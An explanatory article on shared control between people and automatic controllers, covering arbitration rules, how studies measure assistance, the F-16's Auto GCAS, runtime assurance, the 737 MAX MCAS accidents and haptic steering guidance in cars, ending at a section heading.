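# Shared control between people and autonomous systems in robotics and games

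## What shared control is and how its claims are measured

In shared control, a person and an automatic controller both send commands to the same machine, and a rule turns their commands into the one the machine carries out. It lies between teleoperation, where a person directs every movement from a distance, and full autonomy, where no person gives commands. Engineers have applied it to surgical robots, wheelchairs, drones, cars and spacecraft, and researchers have tried it in video games. *Autonomy in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Selvaggio, Cognetti and colleagues, 2021) describes the general aim as combining a human's cognitive skills with a robot's robustness and precision.

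In a hypothetical case, a woman with limited use of her hands uses a joystick to move a robot arm mounted on her wheelchair. A cup and a bottle stand on the table in front of her, and she wants the cup. The arm has a camera and a program that could move it to either object without her help. She is the *operator*, and the program is the *autonomous controller*.

Three terms from control theory and machine learning help describe how the woman and the controller interact. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, here the angles of the arm's joints and the positions of the cup and the bottle. An *action* is what the arm does in the next instant, such as moving left at ten centimetres per second. A *policy* is a rule, written or learned, that chooses an action for each state. The controller runs its own policy in software, but it receives only the joystick movements that result from the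 woman's policy, which is in her head.

A *reward* is a number that scores an outcome, such as +10 for grasping the cup and −50 for knocking something over. The *action value*, written Q, is the total future reward expected from taking a given action in a given state. If a fast sideways move has an 80% chance of knocking over the bottle and otherwise ends in a grasp, its action value is 0.8 × (−50) + 0.2 × 10 = −38. A slow move that always ends in a grasp has an action value of 10. These values depend on the reward the designer chose. If the program gives the +10 for grasping the bottle instead, the action with the highest value moves the arm away from the cup the woman wants.

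The *arbitration rule* takes the operator's command and the controller's command and produces the one that the motors execute. Selvaggio and colleagues write it as a function, u = h(u_human, u_machine; θ), where θ stands for the system's estimates about the operator and the surroundings, such as the probability that the operator is reaching for the cup. The command u then changes the state, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

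### Sharing, trading and supervising

The field's basic distinction between sharing and trading control comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, an MIT review of ways to operate underwater vehicles and their manipulators from a distance. The human and the computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they work on it at different times. In the wheelchair example, sharing means that the woman pushes the joystick for the whole reach while the controller bends the path toward the cup. Under trading, she drives the gripper close to the cup, presses a button and lets go, and the program completes the grasp and returns control of the arm to her.

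Supervisory control, an older idea that William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan proposed in 1967, leaves still more to the machine. The person gives a goal ("bring me the cup"), the machine carries it out, and the person watches and steps in if needed. Shared, traded and supervisory control have never been clearly separated. In their survey *Shared Control/Autonomy*, Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues note that early writers counted both shared and traded control as kinds of supervisory control. A person who has handed control to the machine is also, in practice, a supervisor until she takes it back.

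Many researchers also use "shared control" for any imperfect automation that still needs a human. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) object to this usage in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, because many such systems actually trade control. They define shared control more narrowly, as a human and automation acting together in one loop of perceiving and acting, on a task that either could perform alone under the right conditions. This excludes a collision warning, because the human still has to make the decision and the movement. It also excludes the computer that keeps an aerodynamically unstable military jet in the air. The pilot and computer act at the same time but on different tasks, and the pilot could not fly the jet without the computer.

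One machine can also combine the two forms. As de Winter and colleagues point out, a driver may share steering with an assistance system while trading control of speed. Researchers still disagree about which form is safer, especially for cars.

### Arbitration rules

The simplest rule for sharing is a weighted average. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, give its common form:

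u = (1 − α)·u_human + α·u_machine

The blending weight α ranges from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the machine does. Selvaggio and colleagues instead attach α to the human's command, so the same value can mean opposite things in different papers.

Suppose the woman pushes the joystick to the right, giving a command of 10 centimetres per second rightward and none forward, or (10, 0). The controller, aiming at the cup, computes (6, 8). With α = 0.25, the arm moves rightward at 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9 and forward at 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 8 = 2. With α = 0.5, the result is (8, 4). Both original commands have a speed of 10 centimetres per second, but the blended ones have speeds of about 9.2 and 8.9. Averaging two commands that point in different directions slows the arm, which the operator may feel as sluggishness.

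If α can only be 0 or 1, the formula describes switching, in which the arm executes either the woman's command or the controller's. The weight can also differ between directions of motion. With α = 0 for the gripper's position and α = 1 for its tilt, she moves the gripper while the controller keeps the cup level. Farhadi and colleagues class this as a parallel scheme.

Four kinds of rule recur in the literature. A switching rule gives one party full command at a time and switches on a trigger, such as a button press or a drop in the controller's estimated chance of success. A blending rule mixes the two commands, with a weight that may be fixed or rise with the controller's confidence about the operator's goal. A filtering rule, or safety filter, passes the operator's command through unless it would lead to danger, in which case it executes the closest safe command. A learned rule uses a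 trained policy, called a copilot, that takes the state and the operator's command and outputs the machine's action, so it needs no separate formula for α.

These rules require the designer to know different things. If a wall limits safe rightward speed to 4 centimetres per second, a filter that receives (10, 3) needs only a correct model of the danger and can output (4, 3). Blending toward the cup requires an estimate of what the woman is reaching for, and when that estimate is wrong, the assistance pulls against her.

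### Origins of the terms

Hagenow and colleagues trace "shared control" to the early 1970s, when NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory developed an autonomous control subsystem for remote space operations in which signal delay and poor perception ruled out direct control. *A Computer-Based Learning System for Remote Manipulator Control* (Freedy, Hull and colleagues, 1971) describes such a subsystem. The computer recorded what the operator did in which circumstances, built a policy from conditional probabilities, and gradually took over until the operator only started and stopped actions. Two developments of the early 1990s, virtual fixtures and ROTEX, shaped later work. A virtual fixture is a software-made guide that helps steer a remote manipulator as a ruler guides a pencil. *Virtual fixtures as tools to enhance operator performance in telepresence environments* (Rosenberg, 1993) built simple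 ones from touch and sound and tested them on a standard manipulation task. ROTEX, which the European Space Agency (ESA) describes as the first remotely controlled robot in space, flew on the Space Shuttle Columbia in April 1993. Astronauts on board and operators on the ground could both control it, while feedback loops in the robot itself handled fine contact. *ROTEX* (Hirzinger, 1993) reports that with this arrangement the robot opened and closed connector plugs, assembled structures and caught a free-floating object. That paper calls the local loops "shared autonomy", whereas *A Sensor-based Telerobotic System for the Space Robot Experiment ROTEX* (Hirzinger, Grunwald and colleagues, 1991) had called them "shared". Most authors still use "shared control" and "shared autonomy" interchangeably. In 2021, Selvaggio and colleagues tried to separate the terms, keeping "shared control" for systems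 whose level of autonomy a human sets and "shared autonomy" for those that adjust it automatically, but the later survey by Hagenow and colleagues, which Selvaggio co-authored, uses them interchangeably again.

### What researchers measure

A typical study compares how people perform a task with and without assistance. Success rate is the share of attempts that reach the goal. Studies also measure completion time, but this can mislead when researchers time only the successful attempts, because assistance that turns failures into slow successes then appears to make people slower. Researchers estimate safety and precision by counting collisions or measuring the distance between the path taken and the ideal path.

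Most researchers measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that participants fill in after the task. It has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, self-rated performance, effort and frustration. In the original procedure, participants also compare the scales in pairs to say which mattered more, and their answers weight the total, but many studies skip this step and average the raw ratings. The score measures how hard the task felt, which doesn't necessarily reflect how much attention the person had to spare for an emergency.

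Felt control, or *sense of agency*, is the operator's feeling of being the author of what the machine does. Researchers usually measure it by asking participants how much they agree with statements such as "I was in control of the arm." Felt control can fall while the other measures improve. If the controller has the right goal, setting α to 1 may well give the fastest reach and the lowest workload score, but it leaves the woman in the wheelchair with nothing to do. Studies therefore need a third condition, in which the controller works by itself, as well as a comparison with unassisted control. The comparison with unassisted control can show that the assistance helps, and the third condition can show whether the person's contribution improves the result.

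Small sample sizes limit what any of these measures can establish. Hagenow and colleagues searched two general robotics journals and a conference for work published from 2020 to 2024. They found 405 papers and kept 195 after removing surveys, workshop papers and papers that mentioned shared control only in passing. Of these, 41 had fewer than two participants, usually because the researchers ran no user study or demonstrated the system themselves. Studies with at least two participants had a median of 10. Some of the small samples consisted of experts such as surgeons, who are hard to recruit.

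Ten people who each try both modes are enough to detect a large effect. If the average difference between modes is as large as the standard deviation of that difference across people, a standard paired test at the 5% level has about an 80% chance of detecting it. Smaller benefits and harms will often go unnoticed. Safety is even harder to measure because accidents are rare. If ten people make ten reaches each without a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as 3% at the 95% confidence level, even if all hundred reaches count as independent. For someone who uses the arm thirty times a day, that would be almost one collision a day.

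The survey also counts papers by method and field of application. Optimisation methods appear in 41 of the papers, blending in 32, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on a reward) in 20, filtering in 18 and traded control in 12. Many papers are counted under more than one method. Assistive robots are the largest field of application, with 49 papers, followed by general manipulation with 46 and medical robots with 35. Games are not among the ten fields, and the search left out specialised venues, so the figures describe robotics laboratories better than aviation or the car industry.

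Hagenow and colleagues found no common benchmark, meaning a standard set of tasks, measures and comparison systems. A few specialised ones exist, including a target-reaching test and a simulator called Assistive Gym, but many papers use measures invented for their own task. This makes a 20% gain in one laboratory hard to compare with a 20% gain in another. Comparison is also hard partly because the systems are designed for different benefits. Hagenow and colleagues counted 111 papers that mainly aim to improve the quality of the operator's input, 43 to reduce the amount of input, 31 to free the operator's time and 10 to let one person accomplish more, usually with several robots. They suggest a separate benchmark for each benefit. One for saving time, for instance, would give every participant the same second task to do while the robot works.

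Most of the experiments lasted less than an hour. Some problems that trouble beginners may fade with practice, and others would only appear over months. For example, Hagenow and colleagues imagine a household robot that makes good coffee but terrible tea, and an owner who gradually stops asking for tea.

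## Aircraft systems that override the pilot

Most laboratory experiments on shared control last less than an hour, but two aircraft systems that can act against the pilot have been in service for years. The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control just before the aircraft would hit the ground, and its manufacturer credits it with saving at least 13 pilots. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX airliner pushed the nose down in response to false sensor readings on one flight in 2018 and another in 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

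### How Auto GCAS works

In "controlled flight into terrain", a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, unaware of the danger or unable to avoid it. In fighters, the common causes are spatial disorientation, in which the pilot loses track of which way is up, and fainting under the g-forces of a hard turn (1 g is the normal pull of gravity). In *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, Weber (2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to these accidents.

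The Air Force first tried warning pilots, but according to Air Force Magazine, engineers put six different warning systems on the F-16 and the accident rate per flight hour did not change. A warning can't help an unconscious pilot. It must also come early enough for a conscious pilot to react, so it often sounds when the pilot can see the ground and is about to pull up. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998), in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, blamed excessive nuisance warnings, which pilots soon learned to ignore.

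Auto GCAS flies the recovery itself. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) describes a cycle that the aircraft's computers repeat throughout the flight. The system first predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery now, rolling to wings-level and then pulling up at 5 g. It then reads a digital terrain map, using satellite and inertial navigation to locate the aircraft on it. The system scans a fan-shaped area in front of the aircraft. The fan bends in the direction of a turn, and in a steep dive it becomes an octagon, because the aircraft could come out in any direction. The system divides this area into strips across the flight path and keeps the highest point in each to build a side view of the ground ahead.

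Finally, the program lays the predicted recovery path over that side view. As long as the path clears the ground, the pilot flies undisturbed. When the path touches the ground, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up until the aircraft is clear, and then returns control to the pilot.

This is a switching rule, in which the blending weight α jumps from 0 to 1 and returns to 0 after a few seconds. The pilot can still influence the recovery. A conscious pilot can pull harder than 5 g, and Air Force Magazine reports that the first pilot the system saved pulled 7 g and recovered about 1,300 feet higher than the autopilot would have alone. The pilot can also end the recovery at any time, according to DefenceTalk's *Partnership refines, integrates life-saving auto collision avoidance technology* (2012), or switch the whole system off.

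Griffin and colleagues list three requirements in order of precedence: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot's mission, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions is the system's purpose but ranks last, so the system stays inactive if trying to prevent one might damage the aircraft or stop the pilot from doing the job. Monitoring software checks the sensors and computers for this reason. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* gives the example of an orientation sensor that the system cannot verify. The aircraft could be upside down without the computer registering it, and "pulling up" would then fly it into the ground, so the system disables itself. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) breaks "do no harm" into three conditions: the recovery must not injure the pilot or overstress the airframe,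 must not lead to uncontrollable flight, and must leave the pilot able to intervene.

### Why the takeover comes so late

Suppose an F-16 is 600 metres above flat ground and descending at 100 metres per second. Rolling upright takes one second and costs 100 metres. The 5 g pull then gives a net upward acceleration of about 4 g, or 39.2 m/s², because gravity cancels 1 g. Stopping a descent of speed w with acceleration a uses up a height of w²/2a, here 100²/78.4, or about 128 metres. The whole recovery therefore needs 228 metres, and the aircraft reaches that height in (600 − 228)/100 = 3.7 seconds. In general, for a height h and a roll lasting t_roll,

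time left = h/w − t_roll − w/2a

At twice the descent rate, the aircraft loses 200 metres during the roll and 510 during the pull-up. Recovery then takes 710 metres, so starting it at 600 metres is too late. A trigger at a fixed height would be too early for a gentle descent or too late for a steep one, so the designers based the trigger on time.

To find when the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) should take over, test pilots flew at the ground at many dive and bank angles and pulled up when they reached their own limit. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pilots also rated their anxiety at that moment, to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The tests produced a "nuisance budget", the time between the point where a takeover stops being a nuisance and the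 last point where a maximum-performance recovery would just clear the ground. Air Force Magazine gives the pilots' limit as about 1.5 seconds and reports that the designers set Auto GCAS to activate with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds left.

In the example, if the 1.5 seconds are measured back from the last recoverable moment, a pilot who intends to pull up has done so by 378 metres. Auto GCAS acts between 308 and 253 metres. A pilot who is still descending at that point has gone at least 0.7 seconds past the normal limit, which is strong evidence that the pilot will not pull up. An earlier trigger would override many pilots who were about to recover anyway.

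Waiting until 0.25 seconds remain leaves only 25 metres, at this descent rate, to absorb errors in the map, the aircraft's position and the predicted manoeuvre. Waiting this long also requires a powerful aircraft. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) note that certified civil autopilots generally command less than 2 g. A 2 g pull leaves only 1 g of upward acceleration, so stopping the same descent would take 510 metres instead of 128. Light aircraft descend more slowly and can turn tightly. The designs for them add climbing turns to the left and right, so the computer can wait until the last escape route is about to close.

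### Unwanted takeovers and trust

LeClair and colleagues distinguish two kinds of unwanted activation. In a nuisance activation, the system works as designed, but the takeover is unnecessary. An erroneous activation comes from a fault, such as a mistake in the terrain database, and can create a danger where there was none. They propose a limit of one nuisance activation per 1,000 hours of cruise flight. For erroneous activations that create a collision risk, they propose limits of one per 10,000 hours near airports and one per 100,000 hours in cruise.

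Flight tests alone cannot establish nuisance rates this low. LeClair and colleagues base their recommendations on 53 flights of an experimental civil system, totalling 61.3 hours, and describe its nuisance rate as low. Even if those flights had no nuisance activations, the true rate could be as high as one every 20 hours, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate meets the limit of one per 1,000 hours would take about 3,000 hours without a nuisance activation. LeClair and colleagues therefore call for large numbers of randomised simulations.

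For the F-16, the published evidence on trust is mostly qualitative. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base and found that the system's avoidance of false alarms contributed most to their trust. The pilots also valued its reliability, a manoeuvre that matched their own training, and two chevrons on the head-up display that move together as a takeover approaches. They had long experience of the system, and the interviews did not measure how often unwanted activations occur in ordinary service. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* describes a four-year study in which the Air Force planned to follow operational pilots too.

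Pilots could also trust the system too much. Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot who expects to be rescued may fly more aggressively, and that the chevrons could make this easier by showing exactly how much room is left. The design assumes that pilots will fly as they did before they had the system. If they start using it to fly lower, the margins found in the tests no longer reflect how they fly.

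### The record since 2014

The US Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to F-16s in September 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since then. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, also undated, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The latest dated figure is in *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, published by the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il on 2 December 2026. Tal Galaor, head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli subsidiary, is reported there as saying that the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, as she announced that Israel would buy it for its own F-16s. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy is about to fit it as well.

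Before the system entered service, the Air Force projected that it would save 14 aircraft, 10 people and $530 million over the remaining life of the F-16. After twelve years, the number of aircraft saved is already close to the projection. The numbers of people are harder to compare, because the published count appears to include everyone on board, while the projection has about 0.7 people per aircraft. DefenceTalk's repost of an Air Force story gives the same ratio of deaths to accidents, with 24 deaths in 34 F-16 accidents of this kind between 1992 and 2004. At that rate, 12 prevented crashes would mean eight or nine lives saved.

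A "save" is a judgement that the aircraft would have crashed if the system had not acted. The evidence for this judgement is strongest when the pilot was unconscious. *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* (Thuloweit) describes a trainee who fainted in a turn over Arizona in May 2016 while his instructor, in another F-16, called "recover" over the radio. By the time the trainee woke, saw the ground approaching fast and pulled up, Auto GCAS had already begun to roll the aircraft upright. He might have recovered by himself, but this is unlikely because the system triggered so late. A list of saves also leaves out unwanted takeovers, any harm the system caused and any change in how pilots fly. A fairer test would compare accidents per flight hour in similar aircraft with and without the system.

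The FAA VAIL Project makes the stronger claim that the F-16 has had no controlled flight into terrain in the more than eight years since the system was installed. This can only be true of aircraft on which the system was fitted and active. In December 2020 an F-16C crashed into a forest in Michigan at night, killing its pilot. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) attributes the crash to spatial disorientation and lists the pilot's fixation and a degraded GPS signal as contributing factors. AFRL notes that Auto GCAS relies on both GPS and the terrain database. A navigation fault can distract the pilot and also shut down the protection, because the system's first priority is to "do no harm".

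AFRL also states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of deaths from controlled flight into terrain in the F-16. Lyons and colleagues describe the figure more carefully, as the share of historical incidents that the system was designed to prevent, so it is not a success rate measured in service. Griffin and colleagues report that the tested version could prevent all historical F-16 accidents of this type with the landing gear up, which leaves out crashes during landing.

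### Simplex and runtime assurance

Auto GCAS resembles a more general design called the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). The design lets engineers use a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, by running it alongside a simple, verified backup. A small piece of decision logic chooses between the two. One of Sha's examples is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary controller that uses the older, well-tested control laws of the Boeing 747.

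The design depends on a *recoverable region* R, the set of states from which the backup can still keep the system safe. At each step, the decision logic predicts the state that the untrusted command would produce. If that state is in R, the system executes the command. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately, while the system is still in R. As long as the backup always keeps the system in R once it has control, and R contains no crash states, a system that starts in R never leaves it and therefore never crashes.

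In the F-16 example, R consists of all heights above 228 metres at a descent rate of 100 metres per second. If the computer checks ten times a second, the aircraft loses 10 metres between checks. At 245 metres, the pilot may continue because the next check would come at 235. At 235, the next check would come at 225, which is outside R, so the recovery must start at once. This argument holds whatever the pilot's intentions or skill, so the untrusted controller can equally be a human, a neural network or a program full of bugs. Engineers call this kind of protection *runtime assurance*. It relies on a monitor that checks behaviour during operation, not on a proof made beforehand. LeClair and colleagues' experimental civil system uses software that NASA built this way.

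The guarantee holds only if the sensors report the true state, the terrain map is right, and the backup performs as the model predicts, even in wind or with a damaged wing. The decision logic and the backup must also keep working when the complex controller fails, and nobody may interfere with the recovery. The guarantee covers only the dangers that the designers included. Air Force Magazine points out that an aircraft pulling up to avoid the ground could hit another aircraft, which is why the Air Force and Lockheed Martin later developed a combined system for both kinds of collision.

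Auto GCAS departs from the pure design by leaving control with the pilot, the untrusted party in Sha's scheme, when its monitors find a problem. The guarantee then no longer holds. The designers accepted this because a mistaken takeover can kill a pilot who was flying safely. Some safety filters avoid an abrupt switch by making small, continuous corrections to the operator's command, an approach also used in racing assistance.

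### MCAS and the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. At a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, the engine housings produce extra lift that tends to raise the nose. As the aircraft nears a stall, the point at which the wing loses lift, the pilot can pull the nose up with less force than the minimum certification rules require. Boeing added MCAS to make the aircraft handle more like earlier 737s.

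A 737 pilot can raise or lower the nose in two ways. The control column moves the elevators, hinged surfaces at the back of the tailplane. Thumb switches on the control wheel drive a motor that tilts the stabiliser, the front part of the tailplane. Pilots call this trimming, and normally use it to relieve the force on the column. MCAS moved the stabiliser with the same motor.

According to the final report on Lion Air flight 610 by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019), MCAS acted when the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold. It then moved the stabiliser nose-down by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed, which took about nine seconds at 0.27 degrees per second. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS read only the one connected to the flight control computer active on that flight.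 An earlier version had also required high g-forces and could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees. Boeing removed the g-force condition and raised the limit when it extended MCAS to lower speeds.

Pulling back on the column did not stop MCAS. On earlier 737s, a switch at the base of the column halts automatic nose-down trim when the pilot pulls back. Boeing bypassed this switch for MCAS because a pilot close to a stall may already be pulling back, and the switch would then have stopped MCAS when it was needed. The pilot could still raise the nose with the elevators, but this took more force as the stabiliser moved, eventually more than the crew could hold.

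The thumb switches interrupted MCAS, but it could start again five seconds after the pilot released them if the sensor still showed a high angle. Each new activation could move the stabiliser by up to another 2.5 degrees, and the number of activations was unlimited. To stop them for good, the crew had to cut power to the trim motor with two switches on the centre console. They then had to turn the stabiliser by hand with a wheel.

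On 29 October 2018, the left sensor of Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. Mechanics had installed it the day before without discovering the error. The crew of the previous flight had the same fault, cut power to the trim motor and landed safely. The crew of flight 610 left the motor powered. The captain countered MCAS more than twenty times, then handed control to the first officer, whose trim inputs were too short to keep up. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

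The Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report (2019) on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 shows the cycle in the recorded trim positions, where lower numbers mean more nose-down. The aircraft crashed on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. Shortly after take-off, the left sensor read 74.5 degrees and the right one 15.3. MCAS moved the stabiliser from 4.6 units to 2.1 in nine seconds, and the pilots trimmed it back to 2.4. Five seconds later MCAS moved it to 0.4, and the pilots brought it back to 2.3. They then cut power to the motor, so a third MCAS command had no effect. But the aircraft was flying very fast, the air pressed hard on the stabiliser, and the first officer reported that manual trim was not working. Near the end, the recorder shows two brief nose-up inputs from the thumb switches, which means the motor had power again. Five seconds after the second input, MCAS moved the stabiliser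 from 2.3 to 1.0 and the aircraft dived.

Investigators still disagree about why the Ethiopian sensor failed. The Ethiopian final report (2022) attributes the failure to an electrical fault dating from manufacture, while the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) believes an object, probably a bird, struck the sensor. The difference matters little for the design of MCAS, because either event could produce a false reading, and one false reading was enough to activate MCAS.

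Boeing had relied on the pilots as the safeguard. It expected crews to recognise unwanted stabiliser movement and counter it with the column, trim and cutout switches, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019). The simulator tests behind this assumption moved the stabiliser without reproducing the other symptoms of a failed sensor. The accident crews also faced a shaking control column that warned of a stall, and conflicting speed and altitude readings. They were less prepared, too, because Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight crew manual.

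The FAA set out the redesign in its *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), when it let the aircraft return to service. The new software compares the readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. MCAS can activate only once each time the angle of attack rises above the threshold. The software also limits the stabiliser's movement so that the pilots can always control the nose with the column alone. The FAA also required simulator training.

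### Comparing the two systems

| | Auto GCAS | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Predicted recovery path touches the terrain | One measured angle above a threshold, with flaps up and autopilot off | Same threshold, with both sensors in agreement |
| Authority | Flies a full roll and 5 g pull-up | Up to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser each time, with no cap on the total | Never more than the column can counter |
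| Repetition | Ends when clear of terrain | Could restart five seconds after the pilots' trim input | Once per high-angle event |
| Sensing | Navigation, terrain map and integrity monitors | One sensor | Two sensors, compared |
| Override | Pilot can end the recovery or switch the system off | Thumb switches paused it, and the cutout switches stopped it | Column alone is enough, and both sets of switches still work |

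Auto GCAS has far more authority than MCAS had, so authority alone does not explain the MCAS accidents. One difference is that Auto GCAS has monitors designed to disable it when its information is wrong, whereas the original MCAS kept acting on one sensor even when its reading differed from a second sensor's by nearly 60 degrees. The direction of the error also mattered, because a mistaken Auto GCAS recovery usually takes the aircraft away from the ground, while a mistaken MCAS activation pointed it at the ground shortly after take-off. LeClair and colleagues make a similar point about light aircraft. Automatic stall protection can push the nose down when ice blocks an airspeed sensor, which they consider potentially more severe than a false command from a ground-avoidance system.

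They also take from the 737 MAX the general lesson that showing a safety system prevents accidents is not enough, because it may cause others. They propose a risk ratio, the expected number of collisions with the system divided by the number without it. Suppose a fleet would have ten collisions without the system. With it, two still happen in situations it does not cover, one happens because a recovery fails, and the system itself causes one. The ratio is 4/10, or 0.4, and the system is worth having. If the system caused eight collisions instead of one, the ratio would be 11/10, or 1.1, even though it still prevented seven of the original ten.

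Even a low ratio may not satisfy the people who fly with the system. LeClair and colleagues argue that collisions the system causes deserve a stricter limit than collisions it fails to prevent, because the first kind kills people who were in no danger. They also require that, at the moment of takeover, the automatic recovery be more likely to succeed than an average pilot with the same time left. Auto GCAS can meet this condition more easily because it triggers when the pilot has almost no time left. MCAS had no such limit on when it could act, and on both accident flights it took effect while the pilots were still able to fly the aircraft.

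## Steering guidance and control handovers in cars

Automatic emergency braking acts just before a collision if the driver has not, much as Auto GCAS pulls up an F-16 to keep it from hitting the ground. Other driving aids work for minutes or hours at a time, and the driver must be able to correct them throughout. These aids take two main forms. In *haptic shared control*, a motor turns the steering wheel while the driver holds it, so the driver feels what the automation is doing and can overpower it. In *traded control*, the car drives by itself until it issues a takeover request or the driver notices a problem, and the driver then takes over.

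### Guidance through the steering wheel

Steele and Gillespie, in *Shared Control Between Human and Machine*, proposed a motorised wheel that would let a driver steer a vehicle and sense its automation through the same device. In 2005, Griffiths and Gillespie, in *Sharing Control Between Human and Automation Using Haptic Interface*, tested a later version in a driving simulator. Their program finds the point on the road's centreline nearest the car, moves 10 metres further along the line, and calculates the steering-wheel angle that would head the front wheels toward that spot. The motor then applies a torque, or twisting force, of

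τ = K(θ_target − θ)

where θ is the actual angle of the wheel and K is the stiffness of the guidance. The motor behaves like a spring that pulls the wheel toward the target angle. Griffiths and Gillespie set K to 1.2 newton-metres per radian (a radian is about 57 degrees). They also capped the torque at 0.82 newton-metres, which the wheel reaches when it is 39 degrees from the target and which any adult can overcome.

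Suppose the target is straight ahead, but the driver wants to turn the wheel by 0.4 radians, or 23 degrees, to avoid a box on the road. With K = 1.2, the driver must hold the wheel against a torque of 0.48 newton-metres, which feels like a weight of about 250 grams at the rim of a wheel 38 centimetres across. With K = 10.8 and no cap, the torque is 4.32 newton-metres, and the weight is 2.3 kilograms.

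The driver's arms also act roughly like a spring, which pulls the wheel toward the angle the driver wants. If K_driver is the stiffness of the arms, and the torque from the tyres is left out, the wheel settles where the two pulls cancel:

θ = (K_driver·θ_driver + K·θ_target) / (K_driver + K)

This is the blending formula with α = K/(K_driver + K). With K_driver = 3.6, the soft setting gives α = 0.25 and the wheel turns to 0.3 radians, while the stiff setting gives α = 0.75 and the wheel turns to only 0.1 radians. To reach 0.4, the driver must push harder or tense the arms, which raises K_driver and lowers α. The driver can therefore change the weight at any moment, whereas in a software blend the program sets it. If the driver lets go, K_driver falls to zero, so α becomes 1 and the automation steers alone.

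Choosing K involves a compromise. Stiff guidance holds the car in its lane against wind and sloping roads, as Griffiths and Gillespie point out, but it is harder for the driver to overrule.

A traded system can use the same sensors and target angle, but it usually switches off as soon as the driver steers or brakes, so α drops from 1 to 0. The system's level of automation, on a scale from 0 to 5, determines what the driver may do before then. Mueller, in *Advanced driver assistance*, explains the scale for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the driver may look away under certain conditions but must take over on request. A Level 4 car needs no driver within a defined area.

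### Early steering experiments

Griffiths and Gillespie asked 11 people to drive a simulated car at a fixed 15 miles per hour along a winding two-kilometre road. The drivers had to follow the centreline and steer around 30 obstacles on it. The automation could not detect the obstacles and would have driven into every one. Each driver completed six five-minute runs, with and without guidance in three conditions.

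| Condition | Error in following the line, with guidance | Obstacles hit, without and with guidance | Other effect of guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving only | 30% lower | 0.57% and 2.8% | None measured |
| Screen blank except for one-second glimpses on request | 41% lower | 1.8% and 6.4% | 29% fewer glimpses |
| Driving while locating sounds | 38% lower | 3.4% and 4.3% (difference not significant) | Answers 18 milliseconds faster |

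The error figures cover only driving where the automation's target was right, because they leave out the seconds around each obstacle, where it was wrong. In the driving-only condition, the group met 330 obstacles in each mode and hit about two without guidance and nine with it. Drivers overruled the guidance successfully more than 97% of the time, after only one practice run. But they were driving at the speed of a bicycle, and they had been told to expect the obstacles, which made them easier to avoid.

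Later simulator studies found similar gains in accuracy. *Should Drivers Be Operating Within an Automation-Free Bandwidth?* (Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter, 2015) compared continuous guidance with guidance that acts only when the car strays past a set limit. According to de Winter and colleagues, drivers in that study averaged 23 centimetres from the lane centre when steering manually, and 14 or 16 with guidance. On a narrow road, Melman and colleagues (2017) found a smaller improvement, from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres. Their drivers also sped up, from 105.7 to 113.3 kilometres per hour, which raises the energy of a crash by about 15%. The speed increase disappeared when the researchers made the guidance fade above a threshold speed.

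Mulder and colleagues (2012) found that drivers with steering guidance strayed less from the lane than either manual drivers or a car steered by the guidance alone. The guidance was deliberately weak, so it was easy to outperform on its own. Stiffer automatic steering can hold a lane more accurately than a human.

### When guidance is wrong or stops

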